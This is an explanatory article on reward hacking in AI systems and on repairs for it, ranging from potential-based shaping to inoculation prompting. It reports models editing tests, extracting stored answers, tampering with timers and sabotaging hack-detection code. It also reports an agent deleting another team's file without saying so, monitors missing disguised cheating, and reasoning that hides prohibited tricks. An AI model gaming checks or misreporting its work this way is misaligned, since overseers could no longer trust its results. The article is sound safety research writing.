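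When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero. But models also completed fewer of the original, solvable tasks, because tests help a programmer understand what the code should do. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored performance on the original tasks and prevented models from editing the tests. It did not stop them from writing special cases or using objects that compared as equal to everything.

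The choice matters because a weak standard affects how models behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and found that 33% of agents cheated in the first round when told that passing the visible tests was enough.

Hidden tests also stop working if the model can extract their contents. In June 2026, the research organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it had put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a hidden test suite. A Go program has no hidden criteria to extract, because it is given the rules for ending and scoring the game.

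### Reading what the model did

For most tasks, somebody has to read the transcript, which records the model's actions and any reasoning it wrote down. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring software had already calculated the correct answer to compare with o3's. o3's program searched the computer's memory of running functions, found that answer and returned it. The program also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the processor to finish, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

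METR found suspicious runs in two ways. On tasks with no upper limit on the score, its staff examined unusually high scores. On tasks where every success scored 1, they had another model read the transcripts. People then checked the flagged runs, since both methods raised many false alarms.

METR compared the methods by trying both on runs by an earlier Claude model. It found three cases of cheating with the high-score method and four with the monitoring model. Two cases were found by both, so METR found five in all. If the methods missed cases independently, the standard estimate of the total would be 3 × 4 ÷ 2 = 6, meaning that both missed one case. Both probably miss the subtlest cases, so the real number could be higher.

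Cheating rates varied widely between sets of tasks. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, which contains harder AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and gave the model the idea of doing so. But the tasks also differed in difficulty and in the software around the model.

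In one of these cases, METR asked o3 whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Older examples did not raise this problem, because the boat in Coast Runners could not have known that people wanted it to race. On one task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It also cheated in 14 of 20 runs when METR presented that task as help for scientists whose work had real consequences, although it may well have recognised the story as artificial.

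However, asking a model about its behaviour is not a dependable way to detect cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a monitoring model to review its cybersecurity tests, in which a model must find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat in some runs. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often wrote no reasoning about the cheating beforehand.

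AISI also accidentally misconfigured a test so that it was impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

Monitoring models also miss many cases of cheating. Zhong and colleagues gave their monitors transcripts in which they knew the model had cheated. The monitors caught 86–89% of cases on the short puzzles but only 42–65% on the software repairs. In one case they missed, the model had preferred an outdated setting that the task told it to stop using, and justified this as "backward compatibility". The model may have misunderstood the task, but its repair passed a test that no correct repair could pass.

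Undetected cheating also makes models look more capable than they are. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked every transcript. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. According to Kouremetis, an earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark. That figure is not directly comparable with Kouremetis's results, because NIST counted all its logs and used older runs collected for other purposes. NIST had people confirm each case it reported, but its review tool could still miss some.

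### Rates for the latest models

In early December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the average share of runs in which an agent cheated across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

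| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. With only 25 scenarios, small differences mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so chance could easily have affected the order near the top, but it can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

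Gray Swan counts other behavior besides score tampering as specification gaming. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a storage area that several teams shared. It freed the space in a way nobody wanted, by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate doesn't mean that it would behave well in every test. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, used the chess engine in every run of Hoang's first experiment, where the prompt didn't forbid it. A rate depends on the scenarios, the clarity of the rules and the definition of cheating. AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suggests that the details of training matter more. In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet,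 so developers can evidently change the rate.

### Can gaming spread to other behaviour?

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) tested whether learning to cheat on coding tests affects a model's behavior beyond those tests. The researchers started with a model trained only to predict text and taught it about ways of fooling graders, through specially written documents or prompts. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks that they knew a model could game.

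The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in evaluations unrelated to passing unit tests. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims, reasoned about harmful goals of its own and pretended to share its developers' values. When they gave it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs.

Standard safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues found three measures that worked better: preventing the cheating, using more varied situations in safety training, and telling the model that cheating was acceptable in the training tasks. With the last measure, the model still learned to cheat but mostly did not misbehave elsewhere.

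That result suggests that the effect of cheating depends on whether the model has permission to cheat. A model that cheats against its instructions may learn that it is the kind of system that breaks rules, but it breaks no rule if cheating is allowed. The experiment does not show how often this spread happens in normal training, because the researchers chose tasks with known loopholes and taught the model about them beforehand.

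Cheating can also pass from one agent to another without further training. Vaid gave agents a shared record of their teammates' submissions. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated too. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Agents also repeated the behaviour on a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. Copying an accepted solution may be partly a reasonable guess about what the task allows, much like Astra's use of the chess engine. That explanation is less convincing for the agents that copied solutions labelled as rejected.

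### Acting on beliefs about the grader

Besides particular tricks such as editing test files, a model could learn a general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that, whatever the task. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that pursues reward and one that pursues the user's goals behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpful work. Similarly, the agent that had learned to run to the end of the level behaved like one that had learned to get the coin until researchers moved the coin.

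Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The July 2026 study, by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used this method:

1. Write thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe a grader as rewarding one thing and OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite.
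2. Train a copy of the model on those documents, so that it absorbs the claims as facts.
3. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same task, and measure how much their behaviour differs.

The documents describe preferences but never show an AI system acting on them, so the model has no example to copy. The swap matters because a model trained only on descriptions of the grader's preferences might treat them as the users' preferences too.

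In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its coding task. The researchers tried this on two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
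|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept or broke its promise depending on which it believed the grader would reward. When it believed the grader valued honesty, it kept the promise more often than the early version did, even though its documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. More training had therefore made its honesty depend more on what it thought would earn a reward, rather than simply making it less honest. The late version had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so most of the change came from the copy that learned to expect a reward for honesty.

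Sometimes the model's written reasoning shows this directly. In one transcript, the late version writes that the leadership treats a broken promise as a serious failure. It then reasons about how the grader will mark the task, makes the promise and breaks it. Højmark and colleagues chose this example for its clarity. They do not rely on such reasoning for their measurements, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down.

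They found a similar trend with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The late version favoured the grader's preferences more strongly than the early one did, while its choices between users, the leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. The method also gave sensible results on models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat by editing tests. For one of them, the average difference in the grader's favour on one feature of coding style rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86. For the other, it rose only from 2 to 15.

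The main evidence comes from a single training run, on versions of o3 that OpenAI never released, mostly on short coding tasks. The researchers also had to revise their documents repeatedly before the method worked reliably. If they found no reward-seeking in a new model, they could not be sure whether the model was free of reward-seeking or the documents had failed to convince it.

Reward-seeking would complicate every test in this section. Astra stopped using the chess engine when the rules became clear. This fits equally well with a model that aims to do as people ask and one that avoids engine use because it predicts a penalty from the evaluator. The same two explanations fit a low cheating rate, but they predict different behaviour when a model treats a task as ungraded.

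### How far the danger extends

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiment in which a gripper only seemed to grasp an object, fears that this kind of training will end very badly. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that developers reward models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

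In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different view of the pace. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will adapt more slowly, and that this slower adaptation will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Graded training would help explain such a gap, since developers can run it millions of times on tasks that software can mark, but much less easily on tasks that need human judgement.

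The two views differ most on how much of what models learn from graded tasks carries over to everything else. The Anthropic study and the o3 results support Christiano's account of what models can learn from a grader, but neither involved anything close to a takeover, and neither supports a particular date. The gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe is a reason to doubt that a model superb at coding would be equally good at gaining power over people and institutions, which is an open-ended task.

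But the gap doesn't make cheating less likely on open-ended work, where cheating is also harder to catch. METR gives AI safety research as an example. Others can measure how much a model has sped up a program, but a model that proposes a way to make AI safer may only have to convince the person reading the proposal.

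## Repairing a reward that is being gamed

When tests show that a system is gaming its reward, the first thing to check is any extra reward the designers added to speed up learning. These rewards cause many problems, but they are the easiest to repair because a theorem from 1999 shows which ones are safe.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. An untrained agent that moves at random will almost never reach a distant goal, so they also rewarded the agent for driving towards it, but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

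Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal after the last. Every move costs 1 point except the move into the goal, which earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each move to the right along the row, a move right earns 2 points and a move left still costs 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back. Riding from the far end to the goal earns 106 points, but going back and forth 107 times earns 107, and the bicycle can keep going indefinitely.

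To repair the reward, the designer takes away 3 points for each move to the left. An agent that goes forward and back then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

Ng, Harada and Russell generalised this repair in 1999. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward when the agent moves from *s* to *s′*:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

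Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. The theorem states that a policy is best with the extra reward if and only if it is best without it. The paper also proves that for any extra reward of a different form, there is some environment in which it changes which policy is best.

For a task that ends, the proof is mostly addition, as Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. With γ at 1, the extra rewards over *N* steps are

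(Φ(s<sub>1</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>)) + (Φ(s<sub>2</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>1</sub>)) + … + (Φ(s<sub>N</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>N−1</sub>)) = Φ(s<sub>N</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. With discounting, the total is γ<sup>N</sup>Φ(s<sub>N</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>). The agent can't change its starting state, so Φ(s<sub>0</sub>) doesn't affect its choices, but Φ(s<sub>N</sub>) might, because the agent can influence where it ends. Grześ therefore requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode stops.

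His counterexample has two end states, one worth 0 and the other worth 100. If the designer gives the first a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10, then without discounting the agent gets 1,000 for reaching the first and only 110 for reaching the second. Setting both potentials to zero restores the original rewards. The potential must also be zero when a time limit ends the episode, so a Go program would need a potential of zero at the last position of any game that the software cut off at move 722.

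### Paying for a lead in Go

Suppose the designers of a Go program want it to win but think it learns too slowly from one result per game. They estimate Black's lead after komi at moves 50, 100 and 150, and use 0.1 times the lead as a helper reward. The table compares two games, again using Japanese counting so that both can be decided by half a point.

| | Small leads, then a win | Large leads, then a loss |
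|---|---|---|
| Lead at move 50 | +1.5 | +10.5 |
| Lead at move 100 | +2.5 | +20.5 |
| Lead at move 150 | +1.5 | +15.5 |
| Final margin | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reward for the result alone | +1 | −1 |
| Result plus 0.1 × each lead | +1.55 | +3.65 |
| Result plus 0.1 × each change in lead, with zero potential at the end | +1 | −1 |

Rewarding the lead itself, which *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* calls direct reward shaping, gives the lost game more than twice the reward of the won game. If the designers gave this reward after every move, a program with a large lead would also gain by delaying the end of the game.

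Rewarding changes in the lead removes the problem. If the potential is 0.1 times the lead, and zero for the empty board and the finished game, the extra rewards in the lost game are +1.05, +1.00, −0.50 and −1.55, which add up to zero. They still help the program learn, because the largest penalty falls in the last part of the game, where Black lost the lead. A program that gave up territory for influence, as AlphaGo often did, would lose some reward at first but get it back by the end.

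If the designers forgot to set the final potential to zero, they would add 0.1 times the final margin to the reward, so the program would be rewarded for points as well as for winning. In the earlier example, one move wins by half a point 90% of the time and the other wins by 30.5 points 40% of the time. The first would now be worth 0.84 and the second 0.75, so the program would still choose correctly. With a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the values would be 0.88 and 1.70, and it would choose the second move. In self-play, two programs learn at once, and Grześ shows that a non-zero final potential can then create a new equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither program can do better by changing only its own strategy.

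The theorem guarantees that the ranking of policies stays the same, but it doesn't guarantee faster learning, and a potential that rates positions inaccurately could slow learning down. The theorem also assumes that the original reward was right. In Coast Runners, the game's own score was the problem, so the designers would first have had to write a reward for finishing the race.

### Confusing good prospects with success

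Klassen notes that the ideal potential for a situation is its value, the expected future reward under the best policy. But Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that going further and rewarding the agent for being in high-value situations can produce the worst possible behaviour, even if only a little of the value gets into the reward.

Their example gives a reward of 0 in a waiting area, -1 on a stepping stone and a large positive amount at a goal. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the waiting area, which takes a long time to leave. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and leaving the waiting area takes 100 steps on average. A full cycle then averages 102 steps and has a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step.

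Suppose the designer sees that the stepping stone leads to the goal and rewards it with 5 instead of −1. Under this proxy, an agent gets about 1.03 per step if it keeps cycling and 5 per step if it stays on the stepping stone. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest available.

Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value in the reward, however small, has this effect if the reward for reaching the goal is large enough and the wait is long enough. A potential-based reward would avoid it. Staying on the stepping stone doesn't change the potential, so without discounting the agent would get nothing extra for staying.

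The theorem covers only this example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the best outcomes are hard to repeat and a promising but unrewarding situation is easy to stay in. They imagine an AI therapist for people with compulsive handwashing. If the therapist is rewarded for each short period in which a patient resists the urge, it could keep arranging short periods and never build up to the longer ones that cure the patient, since a cured patient earns it no further reward.

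### Learning the reward from comparisons

Some goals are hard to write down as a formula but easy to recognise. Nobody has an obvious equation for a good backflip, for example. The method in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, the source of the gripper example, trains a neural network to calculate the reward. It repeats three steps throughout training:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to get more of the predicted reward.
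2. The software picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and a person chooses the better clip in each pair.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the reward network to fit all the choices so far.

The network adds up its predicted rewards over each clip. If the totals are R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub>, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

P = e<sup>R<sub>1</sub></sup> / (e<sup>R<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>R<sub>2</sub></sup>)

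Totals of 2 and 1 give a 73% probability that the person chooses the first clip. If the person chooses the second clip, the algorithm lowers the first total relative to the second. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that a careless click on an easy pair would not distort the reward too much.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. The researchers estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $25 for computing and $36 for 5,000 comparisons at the US minimum wage.

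But the learned reward is a new proxy, and an agent can game it too. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. It kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward network had learned too little from the early clips about how a better player should behave.

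Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this more directly in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They froze reward networks from successful training runs and trained new agents from scratch on the networks' predictions. The frozen networks never gave significantly better results than networks that continued to learn, even though a finished reward network should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse, and their game scores collapsed while their predicted reward rose.

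Marklund and colleagues explain two of these cases. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the reward network had learned to reward a position that usually leads to good outcomes. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, without catching him.

The comparisons can cause this confusion. Someone may choose vegetables over ice cream to stay healthy, even if they dislike vegetables. Similarly, a person comparing two clips may prefer the one that seems likely to end well, but the formula above assumes that they judged only what happened in the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single moves by where they lead, and the comparisons link all the situations, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. In Go, a spectator would probably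 prefer a clip in which Black is far ahead. A reward network trained on such choices would give reward for a standing lead, as the faulty helper reward did.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent gaming only when they froze the reward network. When the judge kept comparing clips of the agent's behaviour, it could mark a new trick as bad soon after the trick appeared. In most of their experiments, though, the judge was a program that had access to the game score and made no mistakes. Human judges sometimes did worse. They tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. This created "reward pits" that trapped the agent in repetitive, useless behaviour.

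More comparisons also can't correct an error that the judges share, as with the gripper. An agent that learns quickly may change its behaviour faster than people can label clips. Keeping the agent close to a reference policy would then give the labellers more time.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Another repair keeps the written reward but changes how the system interprets it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind. The reward is therefore good evidence of what they want in those situations and weak evidence of what they want in others.

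*Inverse Reward Design* uses a test environment called Lavaland, a grid on which a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The designer's training map contains only dirt, grass and the target, and the written reward includes no penalty for lava. The map where the robot is deployed also contains lava, and a robot that takes the reward literally drives through it.

Inverse reward design considers many possible true rewards. Each is a list of weights *w*, one for each feature of the terrain. The probability that a given *w* is what the designer wanted, after seeing the written reward, is proportional to

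P(w) · exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is how plausible *w* was beforehand. φ is how much of each feature the robot meets on the training map when it follows the written reward, so w·φ measures how well that behaviour satisfies *w*. β is how good the designer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) corrects for how well other written rewards would have done. Because the robot meets no lava on the training map, every possible weight on lava stays as plausible as it was beforehand.

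The robot must then decide how to act under this uncertainty. In an example with invented numbers, reaching the target adds 10 to the reward and each dirt square subtracts 1. A short path crosses three dirt squares and one lava square, and a long path crosses eight dirt squares.

| If a lava square is worth | Short path | Long path |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −3 | 2 |
| 0 | 7 | 2 |
| +10 | 17 | 2 |

If the three possibilities are equally likely, the short path is worth 7 on average, so a robot that maximises the average still drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot maximise the worst case instead. The worst case is −3 for the short path and 2 for the long one, so their robot goes round the lava.

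The same method can prevent one kind of gaming. In another version, the robot has two sensors that always agree during training. On the new map, one sensor registers some squares as the target while the other registers them as grass. The designer's reward used only one sensor, but a reward based on the other would have produced the same behaviour in training. The cautious robot therefore goes to a target that both sensors register. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to Coast Runners, where points and winning could look equivalent until the agent found the lagoon.

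Considering what else its designers might have meant by a reward could also help a Go program whose komi drops from 7.5 to 0.5 after training. If they had rewarded White for finishing no more than seven points behind on the board, such a program would try to finish level or ahead, which also wins at the new komi.

In the experiments, the cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one, and avoided it reliably when it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. In a harder version, a classifier had to label every square as dirt, grass or target. It sometimes labelled lava as the target, and both robots did worse.

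The caution also has a drawback, since a robot that avoids everything its designer didn't mention will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask the designer about unfamiliar things. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes less drastic ways to be careful, such as comparing each option with a familiar reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version also has to solve a planning problem many times, and it works only if one of the candidate rewards is close to the true one. That condition is realistic for four types of terrain, but much less so for everything a person might want from a language model.

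### Stricter tests and clearer instructions

For language models trained on coding tasks, the obvious repair is to close the loophole. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, adapted from ImpossibleBench. The model could cheat by ending the program before any test ran or by storing the expected answers. By the end of training, models that had learned to cheat did so in almost every attempt, and they also behaved worse in unrelated situations. When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes and repeated the same training, the models misbehaved less in those situations.

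A developer has to find a loophole before closing it. If the grader is a learned reward network, the fault may be one of many patterns the network has learned. *IR³* (2026) proposes splitting such a reward into a clean part and a part that rewards gaming. The developer can then train on the clean part alone, subtract the gaming part as a penalty, or cap it. A fourth option is to generate several answers and keep one that scores high on the clean part and low on the gaming part.

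Suppose one answer earns 5 for being correct and 4 for flattery, while another earns 6 for being correct and nothing for flattery. Under the original reward, the first answer scores higher, 9 to 6. If only correctness counts, the second leads 6 to 5, and subtracting the flattery score from the correctness score widens that lead to 6 to 1. The repair depends on separating the two parts correctly. For example, extra length can be padding in one answer and necessary explanation in another, so penalizing length could make some answers worse.

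A developer can also tell the model not to cheat. Clear instructions greatly reduced cheating in ImpossibleBench and stopped GPT-6 Astra from using a chess engine, but both tests used models that had already been trained. During training, an instruction that cuts cheating to one attempt in 1,000 would still leave about ten cheats in a run of 10,000 attempts, and the reward for each successful cheat makes further cheating more likely.

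*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes training four coding models with five system prompts, ranging from a request to cheat to a prohibition. The prohibitions delayed and reduced cheating but did not prevent it. They also made it harder to detect, because the models often hid or disguised the cheating in their written reasoning. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, could still identify the tricks as reward hacking but described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking.

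That side effect is a serious problem for anyone who relies on reading the model's reasoning. These prompts also described the tricks they prohibited, so they may have suggested those tricks to the models. A developer could avoid this by giving a general instruction without listing the tricks, although the same study found that cheating also emerged when the models had learned about the tricks from documents instead of the prompt.

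### Permitting the shortcut during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, or even asks for it, and removes that instruction when people use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this with examples of code that passed the given tests but failed on other inputs. They changed the training prompts to request such code. This is meant to let the model learn to follow an unusual request, rather than learn to answer ordinary requests this way.

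In four settings, inoculation prompting reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of the abilities the researchers wanted to teach. Prompts that drew out the behaviour more strongly before training also worked better as inoculation, so developers can choose among prompts with little effort by testing them before training.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two small Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning came to cheat in response to an extra sentence in the training prompt. They exploited the loophole nearly 100% of the time when the sentence was present, and almost never when the researchers removed it for testing.

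Jose and Stastny reproduced, with Llama, Anthropic's finding that this kind of permission reduces misbehaviour elsewhere. Their inoculated models cheated as much as the other models that learned to cheat, but scored about the same on misbehaviour as models that had never learned to. The score averaged ten measures, including whether a model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. However, Jose and Stastny also cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit on other models.

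They also tested whether a developer could inoculate a model in advance, without controlling the prompts in its later training. They trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model's answers then became more favourable to reward hacking and stayed that way when challenged. But after the model learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than a model that had not been trained on the documents.

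The misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with documents, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in the five runs without documents or inoculation. If the documents had made no difference, there would be a 1 in 126 chance that the four runs with documents had the four highest scores. Some of the misbehaviour appeared before reinforcement learning began, so the documents were harmful in themselves. A developer who had only asked the model for its opinion would have thought the inoculation had worked.

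*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a side effect of inoculation prompting. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that asked for them. When the training examples came from another model, GPT-4.1 with that prompt gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. When the examples came from GPT-4.1 itself, the rate was 11.6%, and the researchers saw no misaligned answers with a similar but harmless prompt or with one that asked for correct answers.

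In another test, they trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as a preference for Wagner. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as the training examples. Most inoculated models almost never did so without a system prompt, but the rate was close to 100% with the training prompt, which told them to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Telling them never to adopt one also brought the persona back in many cases, apparently because the wording was similar.

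Adding good examples did not reliably solve this either. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful answers, it gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked for the answers in a format that resembled code, the rate rose to 25%.

These experiments trained models on fixed examples, while Anthropic's model learned by reinforcement from its own attempts and reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues found that both differences tend to reduce the problem but do not remove it. Training on a model's own examples reduced it greatly for DeepSeek-V3.1 but hardly at all for Qwen3-32B. Developers who use inoculation should therefore test with prompts that resemble the training prompt, including ones that mean the opposite.

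*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes labelling each training task with how strong its grading is, so that the model learns how good behaviour changes as grading improves. The developer can then ask for the behaviour that would satisfy a stronger grader. Inoculation prompting is meant to disconnect the flawed part of the reward from normal use, whereas this method is meant to help the model learn from it. The evidence so far comes from two small experiments. The method might also teach a model to pay close attention to how well people can check its work, and such a model could behave worse whenever it concluded that they couldn't.

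Closing the loophole is better than permitting it when both are possible. A model that passes by ending the program early gets no practice at writing the program, even if the prompt permits cheating. Inoculation is more useful against loopholes that the developer suspects but can't find or lacks the resources to close.

### Choosing a repair

1. Compare the reward with what the system did. If it behaved badly and also got a low reward, as KataGo did when it lost its ring of stones, leave the reward alone and change the training.
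2. Remove any helper rewards and train again. If the gaming stops, put them back as changes in a potential that is zero at the end of each episode.
3. If the main reward is wrong and software can check the missing condition, add the check. Restart from a version saved before the gaming began, because the system may keep habits that the old reward taught it.
4. If only people can recognise success, learn the reward from their comparisons. Show them the outcome as well as the promising steps towards it, and keep collecting comparisons for as long as training continues.
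5. If the system will meet situations that the designers did not consider, have it treat the reward as uncertain there and ask before acting. Where nobody can answer in time, it should take the cautious option.
6. If a language model will probably find loopholes that nobody can close, permit them in the training prompt. Don't count on a prohibition, and don't take the model's stated opinion of cheating as proof that the repair worked.
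7. Look for new ways to game the repaired reward. A repair that stops one trick may not stop a variation of it, as KataGo's developers found with the ring attack.
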